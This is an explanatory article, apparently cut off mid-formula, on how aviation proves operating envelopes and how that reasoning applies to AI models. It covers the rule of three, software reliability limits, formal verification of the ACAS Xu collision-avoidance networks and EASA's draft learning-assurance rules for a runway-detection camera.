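# Validated operating envelopes for AI in life-or-death decisions

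## What an operating envelope is and how aviation proves one

An operating envelope is a written set of conditions within which tests and analysis have shown that a system performs to a specified standard. Aircraft have had envelopes for decades. The maker publishes the speeds, weights, altitudes and loads within which the aircraft is safe to fly, and the pilot stays within them. Developers now offer AI models for decisions in which a mistake can kill someone, such as reading a scan, steering a car or picking out a target, and anyone who has to approve such a model would like a similar document. Aviation shows what that document has to contain and how hard the contents are to back up. Researchers argued in the early 1990s that testing alone cannot prove very low failure rates for software.

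### The flight envelope

An aeroplane's envelope begins as a diagram of airspeed against load factor, which is the lift on the wings as a multiple of the aircraft's weight. The structure holds anywhere inside the line. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2014) ties the load limits for everyday flying to this manoeuvring diagram. *§ 25.1583 Operating limitations* (2014), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, lists what the manufacturer must put in the approved flight manual. The list includes a maximum operating speed that the pilot may not deliberately exceed in climb, cruise or descent, separate speeds for flaps and landing gear, limits on weight and centre of gravity, the extremes of temperature and altitude, and the minimum crew. The FAA's *Civil aircraft flight manual, marking, and placard requirements* (2016) prohibits anyone from operating a civil aircraft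 without complying with these limits.

The stall is one edge of the envelope, and the tests for it show how the proof works. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle, usually because the aircraft is flying too slowly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency sets out the tests in *CS 25.201 Stall demonstration* and related rules. Test pilots stall the aeroplane on purpose, in straight flight and in 30-degree banked turns, with power off and power on, with the flaps and gear in any likely combination, and with the centre of gravity wherever recovery is hardest. They then recover by normal technique, and in a wings-level stall the aircraft may not roll more than about 20 degrees during recovery. A warning must begin at least five knots or 5% above the stall speed, whichever is greater. A stick shaker, which rattles the control column and makes a noise,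 is acceptable as the warning, but a panel light alone is not, because the pilot may be looking elsewhere. In icing conditions, the warning must come early enough that a pilot who waits three seconds after it starts can still prevent the stall.

These rules between them contain the four parts of any validated envelope:

- stated conditions (the approved weights, flap positions and speeds)
- evidence of performance inside those conditions (the flight tests)
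- a way to detect that the system is leaving them (the stick shaker)
- a safe response when it does (a recovery that an ordinary pilot can fly)

An operating envelope needs all of its parts. A minimum speed is of little use to a pilot without an airspeed indicator, and a warning is useless if it comes too late for the pilot to recover.

The stall tests also depend on the fact that an aircraft's behaviour mostly changes gradually as speed or weight changes. Test pilots can therefore fly at the worst corners of the envelope, and engineers can infer a good deal about the middle from those tests.

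### Severity classes and one in a billion

Flight tests suit wings and controls. For onboard systems such as hydraulics, electrics and computers, regulators first consider how severe a failure would be. The FAA's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failures into five classes and sets an allowable average probability per flight hour for each. Aerospace standards also assign each class a development assurance level, a letter that determines how rigorously the maker must specify, build and check the function involved.

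| Severity class | Typical effect | Allowable probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less | B |
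| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion or less | A |

In an appendix, the FAA traces the one-in-a-billion figure to British officials certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that onboard systems caused a tenth of them, so they set a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all system failures together. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the limit, one per billion flight hours.

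The resulting number is less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would have about a 10% chance of suffering one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems. The FAA does not treat meeting the number as sufficient. It allows no single failure to be catastrophic, however low the calculated probability, and it does not accept a low calculated probability if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

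### The rule of three

How much testing would it take to show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours? Take the best possible result, a test in which nothing goes wrong. Suppose the system has an unknown probability *p* of failing on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a clean record would be a surprise, so a clean record is evidence against large values of *p*. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

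(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This shortcut is called the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact bound for small medical trials, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 100 trials without a failure, the exact bound is 2.95%, and the shortcut gives 3%. One observed failure raises the shortcut's bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. Drug companies use the rule to put an upper limit on the estimated risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thoroughly and for how long the investigators looked for harm before trusting a count of zero, a caution that applies well beyond drugs.

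For a system that runs continuously, the bound depends on the number of hours without a failure rather than the number of trials. To lower the bound to a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour, the system must run for 3 billion hours without failing. That would take one unit about 342,000 years, or a thousand units running in parallel about 342 years. The test conditions would also have to match real use, and the design could not change during the test.

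The same rule requires fewer trials for modest targets. Thirty thousand trials without a failure support a claim of no more than one failure in 10,000, and many developers could run that many. A claimed failure rate therefore means little without a unit, such as per hour, per decision or, for driverless cars, per mile.

### The 1993 arguments

Two papers published in 1993 examined whether a cleverer method could get around this arithmetic for software. Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center wrote the first, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Observing one failure would take more than 1.1 million years with a single unit, and 114 years even with 10,000 units running at once.

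A possible shortcut is to fix bugs as they appear, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. But the extrapolated trend reached the target only after 23 fixes, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a real command and control system. Early in its testing, the total running time was 22 times the average time to failure achieved by then; by the 130th failure, it was 70 times. Returns diminish because the bugs that cause frequent failures turn up first, leaving those that rarely do.

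The other shortcut is redundancy, where separate teams write three versions of the program and the majority decides. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would allow. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the teams work separately, because some inputs are harder than others. One version's failure is a sign that the input is hard and that the next version may fail too. The same problem affects any plan to have one AI model check another, because both may fail on the same cases.

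Feasible testing also cannot settle whether versions fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures actually occur once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test for a century, probably see no joint failure, assume independence, and calculate a failure rate several hundred times lower than the true one.

Littlewood and Strigini analyzed how confident an observer can be in a program after watching it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. They calculate that, if the observer started with no opinion about the program, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). The observer can therefore give only even odds that the program will last as long again as it already has, and would need to see a billion hours without failure to give even odds on a billion more. A strong prior belief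 would shorten the wait, but the conclusion would then rest almost entirely on that belief. Someone who wants to claim a million hours after testing for a thousand must more or less have believed in the million beforehand.

They then looked for evidence that could justify such a belief. A good track record provides limited support. If a development method has succeeded on all *n* previous projects, the expected chance that it succeeds on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so ten successes out of ten still leave a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. Mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Combining these kinds of evidence supports a somewhat stronger claim, but nowhere near one in a billion.

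The arguments have limits. Butler and Finelli themselves showed that a system needs far less testing if it receives few inputs and can handle test cases quickly. At one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the million years fall to about 16 months. They set this exception aside because a flight control computer takes ten or more inputs a second. But it may matter a great deal for an AI model that makes a handful of grave judgments a day, provided somebody can supply realistic cases and knows the right answer to each.

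In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. They thought the doubt had shifted to whether the test set-up and the method of marking answers right or wrong could be trusted. They also objected to readers who said they had set a fixed limit on what can be shown, typically a failure probability of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 per demand. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. These arguments still do not justify the one-in-a-billion claim for a complex, fast-acting program before it enters service.

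### What aviation relies on besides testing

The FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems. Software-heavy aircraft still fly, so regulators must be accepting some other kind of evidence, and the FAA's guidance relies on several kinds together.

Redundancy lets engineers establish a very low failure rate for hardware without having to observe failures that rare. Suppose a backup has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having already failed unnoticed, and the main unit fails once in a million hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a billion per hour, and engineers can measure the two figures separately. For physical breakdowns, designers can make independence credible with separate power supplies, separate housings and shielding, but they still have to search for common causes, such as a leak that reaches both units.

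Engineers can also build a physical part to withstand more stress than it will ever meet and infer that it will cope with ordinary stress. Littlewood and Strigini note that this inference needs an identifiable stress and a response that varies continuously with it. Software normally has neither, since one combination of inputs can trigger a failure when similar combinations do not.

For software, then, the main support is traceability. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, the developer must link each requirement to the code that implements it, the tests of that code and their results. The links must also run from the code back to the requirements, to show that all of the code has a purpose. The assurance level sets how strict this work has to be, but it does not provide a measured failure rate. An earlier edition left out numerical targets for software errors because no available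 method could estimate them with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini read this to mean that, since nobody could prove the required rate, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted".

The remaining support is service history. Designers change proven systems in small steps, and the FAA lets the maker of a novel system begin with extra conservatism and relax it as service data come in. The agency has kept the Concorde-era numbers because it judges that aircraft designed under them have proved acceptably safe. That record is good evidence for the whole package of practices but weaker evidence for any one of them. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that the industry had collected little hard data on which practices reduce failures.

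### Where a trained model breaks the chain

Software certification depends most on tracing a program back to its requirements, which machine learning prevents. Programmers write conventional flight software line by line to meet requirements, but a neural network's behaviour comes from parameters, often millions of them, that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) explain in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* why an auditor cannot trace these parameters back to requirements. Different inputs activate different subsets of the parameters, so nobody can isolate one parameter's effect on the output. The parameters' values come from the data and correspond to no physical quantity or written requirement. The network's intermediate layers also form representations that people cannot interpret.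 A reviewer can therefore read all the code that runs the network and learn almost nothing about whether it will recognise a runway.

Durand and colleagues, who work at the autonomous-flight company Xwing and at Stanford University, propose certifying an AI system by its performance, without examining its internal workings. The applicant first writes down an operational design domain (ODD), which is the term in aviation AI and driving for the list of conditions a function is designed for. For a landing camera, these would include location, weather, time of day and runway type, along with how often each is likely to occur. A separate team keeps a test set that the developers never see, and the applicant estimates the probability of failure across the domain.

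This brings back the statistics that traceability had let aviation avoid. Durand and colleagues keep them manageable by limiting the network's role. In their illustrative analysis, failing to detect the runway counts as a major failure, allowed once in 10,000 approaches, because the network does not operate the controls and conventional software bounds and monitors its output. By the rule of three, 30,000 approaches without a missed detection would support that figure, if they were independent and representative of real ones. If the network were the only safeguard against a crash, the target would be one in a billion, which would be impractical to test this way. Regulators' draft rules also cap the assurance level allowed for machine-learned components.

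A trained model also makes it harder to detect the edge of the envelope. An airspeed indicator directly measures how close the aircraft is to a stall, but no standard instrument shows how far a photograph or a patient's record lies from the examples on which a model was trained. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was built and tested on and the cases it is used on. Littlewood and Strigini described the same problem in ordinary software. They wrote that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and they knew of no way to translate it to another environment.

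One substitute for the missing instrument is a runtime monitor, a separate check that detects during operation when the system is leaving its envelope. Another is the model's stated confidence, which is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A developer can then set a confidence threshold below which the model abstains, passing the case to a person or a safe default instead of deciding. Abstention serves the same purpose as a pilot's stall recovery.

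How much all of this has to achieve depends on who makes the final decision. In autonomous use, the model's output takes effect without human approval, so the model's errors are the system's errors unless a monitor catches them. In decision support, the model recommends and a person decides. European regulators planned to start with decision support. The EASA roadmap that Durand and colleagues describe runs from crew assistance, starting in 2022, to full autonomy from 2035.

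A person in the loop is a safeguard only under certain conditions, and aviation applies them strictly. The FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate the probability of crew error, so a manufacturer cannot multiply a system's failure rate by the chance that the pilot misses the fault. The manufacturer has to verify that the warning appears, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly in time. If the crew cannot, FAA guidance calls for changing the task or the system.

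## A collision-avoidance network checked over its whole input range

Testing covers only a sample of the situations a system may meet. An alternative for small neural networks is formal verification, in which a program proves mathematically that the network's output obeys a written rule for every input in a stated range. Researchers have tried this many times on ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones.

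### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu uses seven quantities to describe an encounter between the drone and another aircraft, the intruder: the distance between them, the intruder's direction, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

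The original design stores scores for the five advisories in a table covering 120 million combinations of these quantities. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the table needed over 2 GB even after thinning by a factor of 180. Older certified aircraft computers could handle only about 120 MB, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to approximate the table in 2.4 MB. The designers later split the work among 45 networks to speed up the calculation, with one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the vertical time. Each network has five inputs and 300 hidden units in six layers, and the full set needs less than 3 MB.

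Julian and colleagues' network does not copy the table exactly. Where the table called for a turn, the network chose the same advisory in 90% to 94% of cases. It still did better than the table on most measures in millions of simulated encounters. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) objected in *Reluplex* that simulations cannot rule out faults at untested inputs. An earlier round of certification testing had used 1.5 million encounters. By the rule of three, even zero failures in that many would only show a failure rate below about two per million encounters.

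### How a verifier covers every input

Each hidden unit in these networks adds up weighted values from the previous layer and applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves a positive sum unchanged (the unit is active) and replaces a negative one with zero (the unit is inactive). For any fixed choice of active units, the network reduces to a linear formula. Linear programming, a standard technique, can then quickly determine whether any input satisfies a given list of inequalities.

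The verifier proves a rule by searching for an exception to it. The user describes the range of inputs as inequalities and adds one more that is true only when the output breaks the rule. If no input satisfies them all, the rule holds throughout the range. Any input that does is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it.

A network with two hidden units is small enough to check by hand. Let the input be *x*, the hidden units *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, −*x*), and the output *y* = *a* + *b*. The rule to prove is that *y* never exceeds 1.5 when *x* is between −1 and 1.

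1. Start with rough bounds. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most 2. This does not settle the matter, because it allows for both units reaching 1 together.
2. Split on *a*, and suppose first that it is active. Then *x* is at least 0 and *a* = *x*. It follows that *b* = 0, so there is no need to split on *b*. The output is *y* = *x*, which is at most 1.
3. Now suppose that *a* is inactive. Then *x* is at most 0, *b* = −*x*, and *y* = −*x*, which is again at most 1.

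The two cases cover every possible input and neither contains an exception, which proves the rule for infinitely many values of *x* without running the network. If the limit were 0.8, the first case would contain a counterexample, such as *x* = 0.9.

Two units have at most four combinations of active and inactive, but 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰, a 91-digit number. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their verifier, Reluplex, avoids most of the splitting. It lets units temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs them one by one, and splits a unit into two cases only after five repairs. Tightening the bounds after each step often settles other units, as it settled *b* above. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

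### The 2017 results and the tools of 2026

Katz and colleagues checked ten rules on an early prototype of the ACAS Xu networks. Seven of them appear here.

| Situation and rule | Networks | Result in 2017 | Total run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (low scores are better) | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
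| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead (two rules): never "clear of conflict" | 42 for each rule | All proved | 11 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

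The other three rules held on the single network checked for each, after between 5.5 and 50 hours.

The counterexample in the last row exposed a real fault. The network's output differed from the table's, as simulations had already suggested, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples in the second row came from a flaw in the rule. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they could give "clear of conflict" the worst score even with the intruder far away. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, so the rule did not match what they wanted. Even with only five numerical inputs, experts did not specify the right behaviour exactly on the first attempt.

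A counterexample also doesn't show how common the fault is. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) describes a way to count how many inputs break a rule, and it found at least 23,547 violations of the second rule on one network, with inputs taken to three decimal places. Engineers can also enforce a written rule. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) describes an extra layer that corrects outputs that break the rules. Of the 45 networks, 36 had broken at least one rule, and with the new layer all 45 complied without losing accuracy.

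The run times in the table are out of date. Verification tools compete every year on hardware of equal cost, and entrants must fix their settings before they see the final problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The next year's report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), includes the ten ACAS Xu rules as 186 separate checks, each with a limit of 116 seconds. The leading tools finished most of the checks in under five seconds and proved the first rule for all 45 networks. The winning tool disproved the rule against strong turns, on which Reluplex had timed out, by finding a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. An AI coding agent did most of the work on the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months.

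The tools also handle much larger networks. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, and the largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million. The winner proved all 18 rules set for VGG-16, but each rule covers only slight changes to some or all of the pixels in one particular photograph. The ACAS Xu rules are far broader because those networks have only five inputs, so a few inequalities can describe every encounter of a certain kind. VGG-16 has 150,528 inputs, and nobody knows how to write inequalities that pick out all photographs of a dog.

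When Durand and colleagues chose statistical testing for their landing camera, they raised a related objection, that most verifiers could model noise in the pixels but not a change in brightness or scale. One way round this is to put an image generator in front of the network. The 2026 competition included a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera, combined with a generator so that the input is four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. Several tools settled all 60 checks, proving 59 rules and refuting one. Such a proof applies only to images that the generator can produce, and somebody still has to show that these resemble what the camera will see.

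Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, remain difficult to verify. One of the competition's benchmarks used two scaled-down transformer image classifiers, with about 70,000 parameters each, and the overall winner proved 123 of the 200 rules set for them. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. However, ACT had ten answers marked wrong elsewhere in the competition, and a false proof would be hard to catch on this benchmark because its designers had removed the images for which a counterexample was easy to find.

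Verifiers, like other software, have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. Rounding adds to the problem, since a borderline counterexample may hold on one computer and fail on another. Katz and colleagues had already acknowledged that their rounding safeguards did not guarantee a correct result. The competition's organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

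### From the network to the encounter

Even a correct proof about an ACAS Xu network concerns one advisory for one exact set of inputs. Sensors are imprecise, and the system accounts for this outside the network. Julian and colleagues describe how it considers several possible positions for the intruder, weights each by its probability, and picks the advisory with the best combined score.

A rule proved for the network can fail at that step. Suppose the intruder is equally likely to be slightly to the left or slightly to the right, and lower scores are better. In this invented example, a right turn scores 1 in the first position, "clear of conflict" scores 2 and a left turn scores 10. In the second position, the scores for the two turns are swapped. "Clear of conflict" is not the best advisory in either position, but the system would issue it because its average score is 2, while each turn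 averages 5.5.

An encounter also spans many advisories, and the aircraft move between one advisory and the next. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that there was still no proof that the networks would prevent a collision from every starting position. Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They generously assumed perfect sensors, drones that follow each advisory instantly and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

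Their method works backwards from a near collision, defined as a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet once vertical separation is gone. They divided all such situations into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, a program worked out where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and ran the networks to see which of those positions would have produced the required advisory. It then repeated this step, going back one second at a time. To keep the number of cases finite, it rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks. If the chain led back to a point where the aircraft were still outside the system's range of about 60,000 feet, the program had found a complete path to a near collision. The researchers then replayed that path with the original networks, without rounding.

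Bak and Tran usually found a real failure in less than a minute. In one failure, a slow drone began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but could not get out of the way in time. In another, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back, causing a collision. They point out that the usual safety measure can hide such failures. It compares the number of near collisions in simulation with and without the system, so a system can score well overall while causing some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

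Simulation alone would probably have missed the extreme cases. In 150 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, the drone never flew faster than 452 feet per second in a near collision, but the backward search found a near collision at 882 feet per second.

Bak and Tran then looked for a smaller range of conditions in which they could prove safety. They proved it for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, faster than an airliner cruises, by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000, and they found a collision at 964. The proven range is an operating envelope in the full sense, because they located its edge with a proof on one side and a counterexample on the other. It is also very narrow, depends on all the generous assumptions, and applies to the version of the system that rounds its inputs.

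### Why there is no such rule for a patient

All of this work depended on a definition of danger that engineers could write in feet and seconds. A comparable medical rule might say that if a patient is in danger, the model must advise emergency care. The advice is easy to formalise because it is the model's output. Danger, however, would have to be defined as a set of inputs, which are the patient's words, scans or records. Two people may type the same sentence about chest pain when one has indigestion and the other is having a heart attack, so no set of sentences could include one patient and exclude the other.

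Doctors can write partial rules about measurements, such as always raising an alarm when the oxygen level is below some threshold. A verifier could check a small network against that rule, but a few lines of ordinary code could enforce it without a network. People want a model's judgment for cases such rules do not settle.

Researchers have managed to specify only much more modest requirements for language. The 2026 competition included two small classifiers, one of which sorts medical questions put to a chatbot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a point defined by 30 numbers. The designers took a sentence, generated variants with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing, and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting points. The classifier must give every point in the box the same label. The best tools settled all 1,080 checks across the two classifiers,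 proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662.

A counterexample of this kind may not correspond to any actual sentence, and a new way of describing the same symptom may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the much larger language model that produced the numbers. It shows only that the classifier gives the variants the same label. The label for the original question came from the dataset, so if it was wrong, the verifier would prove that the classifier repeats the mistake throughout the box.

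## Aviation's draft rules for machine-learned components

The proofs that worked for ACAS Xu can't be used for a landing camera, because nobody can write inequalities that pick out every photograph of a runway. Regulators plan to approve such components on evidence about their data, training and measured errors. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is drafting regulations that describe this evidence. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE is drafting a technical standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

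### AI levels and learning assurance

EASA sorts AI systems by how the work is divided between the system and a person. Most of the examples below come from EASA's 2024 guidance, and the description of level 3 comes from EASA (2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

| AI level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information for a person | Runway position on a cockpit display |
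| 1B | Supports a person's decision | A suggested radio frequency, which the pilot checks |
| 2A | Carries out actions that a person directs | Avoiding obstacles while taxiing |
| 2B | Decides and acts under a person's supervision | Managing a communications failure |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Operations with the supervisor remote or absent |

These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E, which depend on how severe a failure would be. A level 1 system can still contribute to a crash if the pilot follows its wrong advice.

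At every level, EASA wants "learning assurance". The developer must show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements and handles new inputs. The usual measures of software testing offer little help. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing about the network.

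Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V, with requirements running down the left side and the matching tests up the right. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a W-shaped process that adds the work specific to learning. Developers turn the requirements into datasets, choose the measures of success, train candidate models, select one, and evaluate it on separate test data. They then convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because the conversion may change its behaviour. Finally, an independent check confirms that the developers used the data correctly and that the data match the requirements.

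### A camera that finds a runway

EASA's guidance applies this process to a landing aid from the Swiss company Daedalean. The aid is meant for small aircraft landing on hard runways, in daylight and in weather clear enough to fly by sight. A neural network finds the runway in each camera image and locates its four corners. Conventional software uses the corners to calculate the aircraft's position, smooths the result over successive images, and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct descent path.

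The system only displays information, so EASA classifies it as level 1A. EASA still considers that it could contribute to failures up to the hazardous class, and to worse ones if someone connected it to the autopilot.

The next step is to list the operating conditions, which for the whole system include altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. The trained component has its own operational design domain (ODD), which adds properties of the image, at least brightness and contrast. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives developers only limited guidance on getting from operational assumptions to the evidence that learning assurance requires.

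### Turning the conditions into a data specification

A list of conditions becomes a data specification when each condition has a range and engineers have decided which combinations the data must contain. Dividing each of the eight conditions into four bands would give 4⁸, or 65,536, combinations. Some are impossible, since an aircraft on the correct glide slope is never both low and far from the runway. Engineers should rule these out explicitly so that they aren't confused with possible combinations that are missing from the data.

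Collecting images for all the rest may cost too much. A common compromise requires only that every pair of bands from two different conditions occur together somewhere in the data. There are just 448 such pairs, and each image covers 28 of them. It can miss a fault that appears only when three conditions occur together, such as a low sun, a wet runway and an aircraft well off to one side.

The data must also contain enough examples of rare conditions. Suppose a low sun shines into the camera on 1% of approaches, and the network fails on 1% of those and on no others. Its overall failure rate is one in 10,000 approaches, but its failure rate in low sun is 100 times higher. A representative test of 30,000 approaches would include only about 300 with a low sun. Even if the network handled all 300 correctly, the rule of three would give an upper confidence bound of 1% for that condition. To support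 a bound of one in 10,000 for low sun too, the developer would need 30,000 low-sun approaches without a failure.

Developers can also derive an ODD from recorded flights. They plot the conditions of each flight, find the region that the flights fill densely, and draw the limits around it. The ODD has to restrict combinations of conditions, not just set a minimum and maximum for each one. For example, if the recordings contain large sideways deviations only at long range, separate limits would also admit a large deviation close to the runway, which no flight has tested.

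By examining the trained network, engineers may find a condition they overlooked. The Daedalean project used saliency maps for this, which show the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps can show that a network relies on unusual runway markings or on objects beside the runway, which makes its real envelope narrower than the written one.

### Training, testing and monitoring the camera

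Several people independently label the training images by marking the four runway corners in each, and reviewers check the labels using a standard sampling inspection method. The engineers then divide the data by runway and by landing, so that the test set includes runways that are not in the training data. Otherwise, the network could score well by memorising particular airports. A separate group prepares the test set, and nobody labels it until testing begins.

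The engineers train the network several times on different subsets of the data to check that its performance does not depend on a small part of the data. In testing, they compare its performance on known and new runways and calculate how an error in the runway corners affects the aircraft's estimated position. For the simpler question of whether a runway is present, they measure precision (the share of detected runways that are real) and recall (the share of real runways that the network detects).

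In flight, the system disables its guidance if an image looks too unlike the training data or if its own estimate of uncertainty is high. EASA's example refers to a method called ODIN for detecting unfamiliar images. ODIN alters each image slightly to raise the network's top score, which tends to rise more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, and then applies a threshold to that score. Because the score comes from the same network that may be failing, this check is much less independent of the network than an airspeed indicator is.

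The pilot can also check the system's output, because the display shows an enlarged picture of the runway with the detected corners, making a bad fit visible. The system records its outputs for later comparison with satellite positioning and, where an airport has one, the radio landing system. The developer can use disagreements to find where the assumptions about operating conditions may be wrong.

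The project demonstrated the method but did not complete a certification. Its test flights used uncertified, off-the-shelf computers, and the engineers did not write all the requirements needed for approval.

### From a safety target to an error rate

An invented example shows how engineers could derive the network's required error rate from the severity of a failure.

1. The target for a hazardous failure is about one in 10 million flight hours. If each flight hour includes one approach, the system may give misleading guidance on no more than one approach in 10 million.
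2. Suppose a separate monitor compares the guidance with satellite positioning and misses one wrong result in 1,000. If the network and the monitor fail independently, the network may be wrong on one approach in 10,000.
3. By the rule of three, 30,000 approaches without an error would support that rate. Without the monitor, the developer would need 30 million.

As FAA guidance requires, the calculation gives no credit for an alert pilot.

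Each approach also involves many images. At ten images a second, the last minute before landing produces 600. If a single bad image could mislead the pilot, the network could be wrong on only about one image in 6 million. But the smoothing software can ignore an isolated error. Suppose that it is misled only when five images in a row are wrong, and that errors in successive images are independent. With an error rate of *p* per image and about 600 places where a run of five could start, the limit is

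600*p*⁵ = 1/10,000

which gives *p* ≈ 4%. The allowed error rate is now about 260,000 times higher, largely because of the assumption that errors are independent. That assumption is doubtful, since successive images show the same runway in the same light, and a network that gets one wrong will probably get the next one wrong too. Counting failures over whole approaches avoids the problem. The requirements in EASA's example likewise apply to errors over sequences of images.

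### Why generalisation bounds are too loose

EASA also asks developers for a generalisation bound, which is a mathematical limit on how much worse a model may perform on new cases than on the cases used to measure it. EASA and Daedalean surveyed such bounds in their first joint report, in 2020, and the landing example combines two kinds. One kind depends on the complexity of the model. A standard version, for yes-or-no answers, is

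*E*(new) ≤ *E*(train) + √{(8/*n*) [*d* ln(2e*n*/*d*) + ln(4/*δ*)]}

- *E*(new) is the error rate on new cases.
- *E*(train) is the error rate on the training data.
- *n* is the number of independent training examples.
- *d* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of examples that this type of model could fit whatever labels they had.
- *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, here 5%.
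- e is the constant 2.718.

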